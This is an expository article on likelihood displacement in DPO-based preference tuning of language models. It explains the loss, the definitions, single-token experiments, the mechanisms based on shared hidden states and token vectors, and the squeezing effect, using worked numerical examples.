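# Likelihood displacement in preference-tuned language models: what it is, how it is detected, and whether it harms the validator

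## Preference tuning, likelihoods, and the two roles of a language model

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to raise that answer's probability relative to the other's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the most popular methods, known as DPO. DPO does raise this relative probability, but it often leaves the better answer less probable than it was before training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

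In an extreme case from *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. The training was meant to make the model prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point in training. The answers that gained notable probability were other spellings of the same word, such as lower-case "yes", so this fall was harmless, but some others are not. This seemingly paradoxical result makes sense once one knows how a model assigns a probability to an answer and which quantity DPO changes directly.

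### The probability of a whole response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever the model has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its turn:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

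Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its number of tokens, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The product is the likelihood of the response.

Such products shrink quickly. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a likelihood of about 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. With a thousand, the number is too small for the usual single-precision format to hold. Practitioners therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of about −1.05 for the ten tokens and −10.5 for the hundred. The logarithm of a probability is always zero or negative, so each further token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A long, careful answer can therefore score far below a short, sloppy one just because it is longer.

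Rare words have a similar effect. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical knowledge built from pairs of sentences, counts a model as correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability. The paper warns that this score can confuse grammaticality with length, naturalness and how expected the words are, so it adds a second test in which the model answers Yes or No when asked whether a sentence is acceptable. Log-probability is thus an unreliable measure of which of two different answers is better. The problem is smaller for likelihood displacement, because the comparison is between the log-probabilities of the same response before and after training, and its length and wording stay the same.

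### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Before preference tuning, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this as ordinary next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of those responses, so lowering the loss raises their likelihood, and displacement cannot arise on the training data as a whole.

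A preference pair adds a second, worse response to the same prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples adapted from a public dataset. When the question is whether garlic helps with colds, the preferred response says it can help but may make you stink, while the dispreferred one recommends garlic as possibly among the best natural antibiotics. When the question is what malaria is, the preferred response quotes a public health agency's definition, while the dispreferred one says it doesn't know. The two garlic responses are much more alike than the two malaria responses, and the similarity between responses matters a good deal for displacement.

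The labels can come from human annotators, who compare two answers directly or rank four of them, which yields six pairs. Votes on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange provide a ranking without further annotation. A developer can also have another language model judge the answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from many models, with rankings by GPT-4.

### The DPO loss

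DPO developed from a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the language model taken after SFT.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that everything sums to one. One can turn this relation around and express the reward through the probabilities. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus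 a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, and this leaves a loss that one can compute directly from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

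In this formula, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the dispreferred one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer, a score computed from the two models' probabilities without a reward model.

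Now write $m_\theta$ for the margin of the model under training, meaning the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the reference model. The loss on a single pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reference model never changes, so $m_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant and the loss depends on $m_\theta$ alone. Where the two log-probabilities sit makes no difference to it. With invented figures and $\beta=0.1$:

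| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, dispreferred | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After training, case A | −6 | −22 | 16 | 0.22 |
| After training, case B | −14 | −30 | 16 | 0.22 |

In case A the preferred response has become about 55 times more probable, and in case B about 55 times less, but the loss is identical. The reference model is meant to stop the trained model from drifting, but it doesn't rule out case B through this loss, because if both responses fall by the same amount relative to the reference model, the two falls cancel.

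Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses, the dispreferred one further, and that the exact impact of this is not well known. Standard accounts of DPO can give the impression that the preferred response becomes more likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, as having one term that increases the likelihood of the preferred response and another that decreases that of the dispreferred one. Jurafsky and Martin describe DPO's update in the same way. This is a fair reading of each term by itself, but training applies both at once to a single set of parameters, so lowering the likelihood of one response can also lower that of the other.

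Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. He also notes that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that developers still use DPO and its relatives because they are simple and cheap to run.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The source of the answers in a pair also matters. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the "policy". A pair is on-policy if its answers are sampled from that model, and off-policy if they come from somewhere else, such as an existing dataset or another model. The original DPO recipe is on-policy at the start of training, because people label pairs of answers sampled from the reference model, which is also the model that training starts from. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that developers would rather reuse public datasets.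 After enough updates, the model may no longer produce either answer in a pair that was originally on-policy, so some variants draw fresh samples during training.

Developers still differ on which models should write the responses used in preference tuning. According to Lambert, work on Tülu 3, an open training recipe released in November 2024, indicated that at least some responses should come from the model being trained. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were instead trained on preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and dispreferred ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This is in line with Delta Learning, the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models produced them.

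A large fall in the likelihood of an on-policy preferred response probably changes what users see, because the model was liable to write that response. An off-policy response may have been extremely improbable from the start, so making it even less likely may change very little by itself.

### Generator and validator

The discussion so far concerns a model used as a generator, which writes answers. A model can also be used as a validator, which judges whether a given answer is correct or which of two answers is better. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two roles with a fact about dogs. The generator prompt is "A poodle is a kind of", and one measures the probability that the next word is "mammal". The validator prompt is "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?", and one compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

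Both numbers can come from the same parameters, but they are probabilities of different words after different prompts, and they need not agree. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, "Yes" was more probable than "No" for the poodle, although "mammal" was a weaker continuation than the answers in many other examples that also drew a strong "Yes". With olives the mismatch ran the other way. "Fruit" was the single most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "No" when Rodriguez and colleagues asked whether olives are fruit. So a measured drop in the probability of an answer says nothing by itself about the verdict the same model would give on it. (The "Yes" in the Llama experiment above was a response under training, not a verdict on somebody's answer.)

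The validator may also be a separate model. It can be a second language model with a judging prompt, or a reward model, which developers commonly make by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single score. Preference tuning the generator then does not change the validator's parameters, and can affect its judgments only by changing the answers it assesses.

Developers rely heavily on validators. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, a reward model ranks many candidate answers and the developer fine-tunes the generator on the best of them. The same kind of filter can pick the best of several answers before a user sees any. Developers also use validators in place of human checking when they evaluate more answers than people could read. Validators label training data too, and most popular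 preference datasets for methods like DPO now use ratings from a strong language model instead of human annotators. Errors in a validator can therefore end up in the next model's training data. According to Lambert, two known biases of model judges are that they favor long answers and answers that resemble their own.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how often a model's generator and validator agree. In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8" and then "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". A model that always says "correct" would pass a test that only asked whether its own answer was right, so on some tasks they asked the generator for both right and wrong answers and checked whether the validator could tell which was which. On others,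 they showed the validator two options in random order. Guessing would give about 50% consistency. In runs from June 2023, GPT-4 averaged 75.8% and GPT-3.5 79.1% over five tasks, while Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9% over six. GPT-4's consistency varied widely by task, with 95.3% on factual questions and 52.0% on a task about which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study also measured agreement, not correctness, and a generator and a validator can agree on a wrong answer. But Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its two roles agreed, without supplying correct labels. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and validator accuracy rose by 6.3%. They used plain likelihood training with no preference loss, so the gain shows that fine-tuning can improve a validator,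 but not how displacement affects one.

Rodriguez and colleagues later required generator and validator scores to correlate across all candidate answers, a stricter test than agreement on the top answer, and found large gaps in open models of two to three billion parameters. Training the validator to follow the generator's ranking closed the gap better than training the generator to follow the validator's. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) instead trains the generator, using the validator's verdicts as preferences and correcting for word frequency. Without that correction, both consistency and the generator's performance got worse. As Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, the better direction may well depend on which role is more accurate to begin with.

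## What likelihood displacement is

In case B of the table above, the DPO loss falls even though the preferred response has become less probable. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in 2024. They credit teams led by Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu with noticing it earlier that year, in six papers.

In *From r to Q* (2024), one of the six, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries fell while the gap between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. They regarded the decline as an expected result of DPO rather than a malfunction. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues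 found that pushing some likelihoods down is useful. Methods that did so, or that drew fresh samples from the model during training, generally beat methods that only raised the likelihood of good responses. Pal's and Pang's teams treated the decline as a fault, and each added a term to the DPO loss to counter it, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) recounts.

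### The definition

Definition 1 in the paper by Razin and colleagues compares a model before training, with parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$, to the same model afterwards, with parameters $\theta_{\text{fin}}$. It applies only if training has lowered the preference loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Displacement has then occurred if the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen:

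$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

It has occurred for a single training example if

$$\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

The two forms can give different results. If nine preferred responses each gain 1 unit of log-probability and a tenth loses 20, the average falls by 1.1, so the dataset shows displacement even though only one of its ten examples does. Similarly, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, a long response can count as displaced even when most of its tokens are about as likely as before. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability had dropped sharply.

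The loss condition applies to the dataset as a whole, so a pair whose own margin shrank can still count as displaced. The definition covers only the training data, but the effect also occurs on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO and found that both preferred and dispreferred responses in the test data had become much less likely.

Related uses of the term are looser. In work on reinforcement learning, "lazy likelihood displacement" also includes correct answers whose likelihood rises only slightly. Using the term for a validator whose verdicts have got worse falls entirely outside Definition 1.

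The table of cases A and B does not show where the lost probability goes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prompt has only three possible answers. A is the preferred response, B is the dispreferred one, and C is not in the pair.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| B (dispreferred) | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
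| C | 0.10 | 0.69 | +1.93 |

Before training, A is twice as probable as B, and afterwards it is 30 times as probable. The margin rises from $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $\ln 30\approx3.40$, a gain of 2.71. With $\beta=0.1$ and the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to $-\ln\sigma(0.271)\approx0.567$, even though the probability of A halves.

Displacement can happen because C, which doesn't appear in the loss, can absorb the probability that A and B lose. If A and B were the only possible answers, A could gain on B only by becoming more probable, and displacement could not happen. A real language model can write an enormous number of other responses, which play the role of C.

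### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Whether the fall matters depends on C. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, A is "Canberra" and B is "Sydney". If C is "It's Canberra", the model has only changed its phrasing. If C is "Melbourne", training has turned a model that was usually right into one that is usually wrong, even though the probabilities and the loss are the same in both cases.

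Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the preferred response, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic when those responses are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that pairwise feedback leaves the quality of the responses ambiguous, so it is unclear whether a fall in the preferred response's likelihood is good or bad. A label records only that response A was preferred to response B, and both may be poor. In that case, a shift in probability towards a good response C would be an improvement. To find out whether this has happened, somebody has to look at the responses that became more likely.

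*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement can do harm in mathematics because only a few responses to a problem are correct. Razin and colleagues go further, saying that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. That seems too strong for written solutions, since the same correct argument can have many wordings, and probability may move from one to another.

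### The single-token experiment

The drop in Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes", mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, who kept it small enough to show exactly where the probability goes. They used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that express or reject a trait, in this case the belief that the ends justify the means. Every answer is a single token.

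They first trained three models with SFT for one pass through the prompts. For statements that fit the trait, they picked the training label at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". For the others, they picked it from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". Then, for each pair of tokens, they chose ten prompts at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on each prompt separately, with $\beta=0.1$. They discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, which left five to ten runs per pair. Because each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples can explain the result.

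A space inside the quotation marks below is part of the token.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in preferred token | Gainers with a similar meaning | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
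| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two tokens in the pair were close in meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model represents words internally.

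Displacement was benign when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", because by step 100 " yes" had gained 0.69 on average and "yes" had gained 0.26. A program that looked only for the exact token "Yes" would still detect a collapse.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" is harder to classify because the result changes during training. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, a bad outcome for a model that is supposed to be learning to say "No". "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight valid runs, but "No" was also among them in half of the runs, so the early rise of "Yes" was not simply a transfer from "No". By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90 and " No" 0.09, so nearly all the probability was back on the right meaning.

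Two other rows look less alarming in detail. Both record the three words that gained the most probability at step 5. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among them in only two of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.004, and "Yeah" in one run, with a gain of 0.13. In Llama-3-8B trained on "Sure" over "Yes", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among them in one of five runs, and "Maybe" isn't the opposite of "Sure". The definition of catastrophic displacement sets no threshold for how much probability must move to worse answers, so in mixed cases like these the amount is more informative than the label.

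The falls in the table are the largest drops between any two training steps, not the changes from start to finish. In the "Yes" over "No" runs of Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it must have started at about 0.47 or lower, and the 0.99 is a peak it reached during training. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more probable after 100 steps than before training, with average gains of 0.18 to 0.86. The exceptions are "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B. On average, the four rows with gains show no displacement under Definition 1 if it is applied to the whole run. Their drops count only if it is applied between two steps within the run. Razin and colleagues have a reason to apply it that way, since the loss fell throughout the runs they kept, but a drop from a peak is weaker evidence of damage than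 a drop below the starting point.

*ACPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for models that handle images and text, also uses the term loosely. It reports displacement under standard DPO because the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose early in training and then fell to about +2. An implicit reward above zero means that a response is more probable than under the reference model. If training began from the reference model, as it usually does, the preferred responses were still more probable at the end than at the start, so the fall from the peak doesn't meet Definition 1 over the whole run.

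Displacement still occurred when Razin and colleagues repeated the Persona experiment without SFT. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to almost zero, and most of it went to " certain". In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell by 0.13, less than it had with SFT, and "Yes" no longer stood out among the tokens that gained. They also tried IPO, which is related to DPO but aims for a fixed margin. "No" in OLMo-1B again fell to 0.01 and "Yes" again rose, while the falls in Gemma-2B were no larger than 0.03. Displacement occurred in every version, but SFT and the choice of loss affect how far the preferred token falls and which tokens gain.

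### How displacement differs from other failures

Displacement is easy to confuse with other failures of preference tuning, such as failing to make the preferred response more likely than the other. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfectly optimizing the training objective would have achieved. DPO rarely corrected a wrong order, and correcting it was harder the more strongly the reference model favoured the worse response. If the reference model favours that response by 50 units of log-probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss on the pair must drop from 0.693 to below about 0.007 before the order flips.

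A model can rank a pair wrongly without displacement. Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred response from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers that of the dispreferred one from 0.50 to 0.45. The loss has fallen and no displacement has occurred, but the model still ranks the pair wrongly. In the three-answer example, by contrast, displacement has occurred even though the model ranks A far above B. Razin and colleagues note that displaced responses often remain more probable than the dispreferred responses they are paired with.

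Reward over-optimization means optimizing a stand-in for quality so far that actual quality drops. Rafailov and colleagues saw signs of it in their summarization model after training had ended. They generated summaries with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and so finds summaries that are more probable under the model. They measured the model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the dataset's preferred ones. Keeping five partial texts instead of one improved the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered it. Displacement could not have caused this drop, because the model's parameters, and therefore the likelihood of every response, stayed fixed during the search.

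Forgetting is the loss of something a model learned earlier. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT on seemingly harmless data made models comply with unsafe requests that they used to refuse. SFT raises the likelihood of its training responses, so an older behaviour became less likely in these studies, whereas displacement lowers the likelihood of the preferred response in the training data.

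A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a model is well calibrated on 100 preference pairs if it gives each preferred answer a probability of 70% and 70 of those answers are correct. If DPO then raises each probability to 95%, there is no displacement, because every preferred answer has become more likely. But the model is now overconfident, because still only 70 of the answers are correct.

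## Why the probability of a preferred answer falls

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the preferred response loses probability. That doesn't explain why this happens so often, since raising the preferred response's probability would lower the loss just as well. It happens often because of how a model computes its probabilities, and it helps to start with a model so simple that displacement cannot occur.

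### A separate score for every answer

Suppose a model stores one adjustable number, a score $z_i$, for each possible answer to a prompt. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models also use to choose the next token:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The margin is then $z^+-z^-$, because the denominator cancels. A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore raises the preferred answer's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$, lowers the dispreferred answer's score by the same amount, and leaves every other score unchanged. The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and how well the model already separates the pair, but it is always positive.

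The preferred log-probability is $z^+$ minus the logarithm of the denominator. When the scores shift slightly, that logarithm shifts by the average of the score changes, weighted by probability, which here is $\varepsilon(p^+-p^-)$. So

$$\Delta\ln p^+=\varepsilon-\varepsilon(p^+-p^-)=\varepsilon\,(1-p^++p^-)$$

This is always positive because $p^+$ is below 1. The result also holds for larger steps, because they still multiply the preferred answer's term $e^{z^+}$ by more than any other term, and therefore by more than the denominator.

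If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.7, the dispreferred one 0.1 and a third 0.2, their log-probabilities change at rates of +0.4, −1.6 and −0.6. The third answer's score doesn't change, and it loses probability only because the preferred answer takes up more of the total.

In the earlier three-answer example, the outside answer C overtook the preferred answer A. DPO on the example's preference pair cannot produce that outcome here, because C's score does not change and A's only rises. Displacement requires several answers to share parameters, so that changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others.

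### Scores that share a hidden state

Language models share parameters in this way. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its token vector $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

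Now hold the token vectors fixed and train only the hidden state on a pair of one-token answers. The margin equals $\langle W_{y^+}-W_{y^-},\,h\rangle$, so a gradient step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. Every token's score then changes by the inner product of its vector with that direction. Here is an invented case with two-dimensional vectors:

| Token | Vector | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
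|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 1) | 0.7 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Dispreferred | (2, 1) | 0.1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Third token | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | +2 | +2.5 |

The direction of the step is (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). The weighted average of the score changes is −0.5, and subtracting it from each score change gives the last column. The margin grows at a rate of 1, so the loss falls, but the preferred token loses probability. The preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors have the same second coordinate, which cancels in the subtraction. The resulting direction points away from both vectors and toward the third token's vector, so the third token gains probability.

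If the dispreferred vector were (−1, −1) instead, pointing directly away from the preferred one, the same probabilities would give rates of +2.4, −5.6 and −5.6. The probability of the preferred answer would then rise and that of the dispreferred answer would fall, as the designers of the training intended.

A more general condition covers any model with adjustable parameters. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the parameters must move to raise it fastest, and $g^-$ for the same thing with the dispreferred response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. As Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show, a small step lowers the probability of the preferred response whenever

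$$\|g^+\|^2<g^+\!\cdot g^-$$

The left side is how much the preferred response gains from being pushed up, and the right side is how much it loses from the other response being pushed down. In the example above, these are 0.29 and 0.79.

The preferred response's probability therefore falls only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is longer, by a factor of nearly three in the example. Similarity alone is not enough, because identical gradients would cancel and leave both probabilities unchanged. Improbable tokens often have long gradients. When only the hidden state is trained, a token's gradient is the difference between its own vector and the probability-weighted average of all the vectors, and the most likely tokens dominate that average.

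Jian and colleagues tracked both sides of the condition while training Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The preferred responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The difference between the two sides started positive and turned negative, as the condition requires. The dispreferred responses became less likely throughout.

### Theorems 1 and 2

Razin and colleagues analysed the same mechanism with the hidden state and the token vectors both in training. Their Theorem 1 covers a single pair of one-token responses. In its full form, the preferred log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

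$$m-(1-p^++p^-)\,\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle-\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}p_z\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

where $m$ is never negative. The second term pulls the preferred token down when its vector resembles that of the dispreferred token. The third does so when other probable tokens lie in the direction of the difference. With only the hidden state in training, the three terms in the example are 1.1, −1.2 and −0.4, which add up to the −0.5 in the table.

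Under Theorem 2, each token $z$ outside the pair gains probability in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$, apart from an amount that is the same for all such tokens. This could explain why "Yes" became more likely in models that learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Token vectors are known to encode meaning as directions. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what makes "No" a refusal. Razin and colleagues found that the difference often had a large component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector, so a token can gain probability even if it has little in common with the preferred one.

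Training the token vectors adds the term $(1-p^++p^-)\,\|h\|^2$ to $m$. This is the separate-score formula multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state. The formulas match because each token vector belongs to only one token, so with a single hidden state it acts like a separate score. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the token vectors are trained, the preferred token cannot lose probability in this one-pair, one-token setting.

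The outcome depends on which part is larger. In the example, the probabilities imply a hidden state of about (−1.95, 7.09). Training the token vectors then adds about +21.6, which outweighs the hidden-state part of −0.5, so the preferred token rises. But suppose every token vector were three times as long and the hidden state a third as long. All the scores and probabilities would be the same, but the hidden-state part would be −4.5 and the token-vector part only +2.4, so the preferred token would fall. Two models can thus make identical predictions, train on the same pair and move in opposite directions, so a model's outputs alone are not enough to forecast displacement.

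### Responses of several tokens

A longer response has a hidden state for every position, because the text so far is different each time. According to Theorem 3, the effects described above still apply at the first token. In addition, the preferred log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

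Here $h^+_k$ is the hidden state just before the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the hidden state just before the $k'$-th token of the dispreferred one. The first sum covers pairs of hidden states from the two different responses, and the second covers pairs within the preferred response. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions at the two positions.

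These sums come from the token vectors, which the model uses at every position in every response. When training lowers a token's probability at one position in the dispreferred response, it adjusts the vectors along that position's hidden state. This also changes token scores at other positions whose hidden states point in a similar direction, including positions in the preferred response. Training the token vectors can therefore lower the preferred answer's probability in longer responses, even though it can only raise that probability when each response is a single token.

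The coefficients show how the damage travels. Take a position where the preferred response continues with token $a$ and another where the dispreferred response continues with token $b$, and call the model's predicted probabilities there $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The coefficient works out as

$$\alpha^-=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi'(a)-\pi(b)+\sum_z\pi(z)\,\pi'(z)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If both responses use the same word, and the model splits its probability evenly between that word and one alternative at both positions, the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. It is positive, so if the hidden states are also alike, lowering the word in the dispreferred response lowers it in the preferred one too.

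Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two preference datasets and found them mostly positive. The inner products were also positive, in over 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The first sum therefore usually lowers the probability of the preferred response, while the second raises it. Setting every coefficient to one turns the expression into the CHES score, which Razin and colleagues use to predict which examples will cause displacement.

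Training on other prompts in the dataset can add to the fall in a preferred answer's probability. Razin and colleagues derived this for one-token responses. A second preference pair lowers the probability of the first pair's preferred token if it lists that token as dispreferred, but it can also do so when the two pairs share no tokens. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and "Sure" is preferred to "Never" for another. If the model also assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Never" after the first prompt, and the two prompts' hidden states are similar, then training on the second pair raises the probability of "Sure" after the first prompt at the expense of "Yes". In the Persona data, the inner products between the hidden states of different prompts were all positive.

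The theorems rely on the unconstrained-features assumption, which treats each hidden state as a parameter that training can move independently. In a real model, one network computes all the hidden states from the text, so an update that moves one usually moves many others. The assumption therefore omits one way for a response to lower another's probability. The theorems also describe plain gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, whereas developers usually fine-tune with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter. And they give the rate of change at one moment, not the result of a whole run.

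The theory is also limited in predicting where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any other response changes, but they found it hard to say which signs its coefficients will typically have. For long responses, the theory can therefore indicate that displacement is likely, but not whether it will be benign or catastrophic.

### The squeezing effect

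Ren and Sutherland proposed a different explanation, which concentrates on the push against the dispreferred response. Go back to the model with separate scores and apply only that push. Lowering $\ln p^-$ by gradient descent reduces the dispreferred answer's score by $1-p^-$ and raises every other score by that answer's own probability. An answer that is already probable thus gets the largest boost. Take a dispreferred answer that was very unlikely to begin with, and a push of strength 1:

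| Answer | Before | After the downward push alone | After both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current favourite | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.422 |
| Preferred | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.477 |
| Other | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Dispreferred | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the middle column, the dispreferred answer's probability falls by less than 0.01, while the favourite's rises by 0.09. In this shift, called the squeezing effect, nearly all of the favourite's gain comes from the preferred answer and the remaining answer, neither of which was the target.

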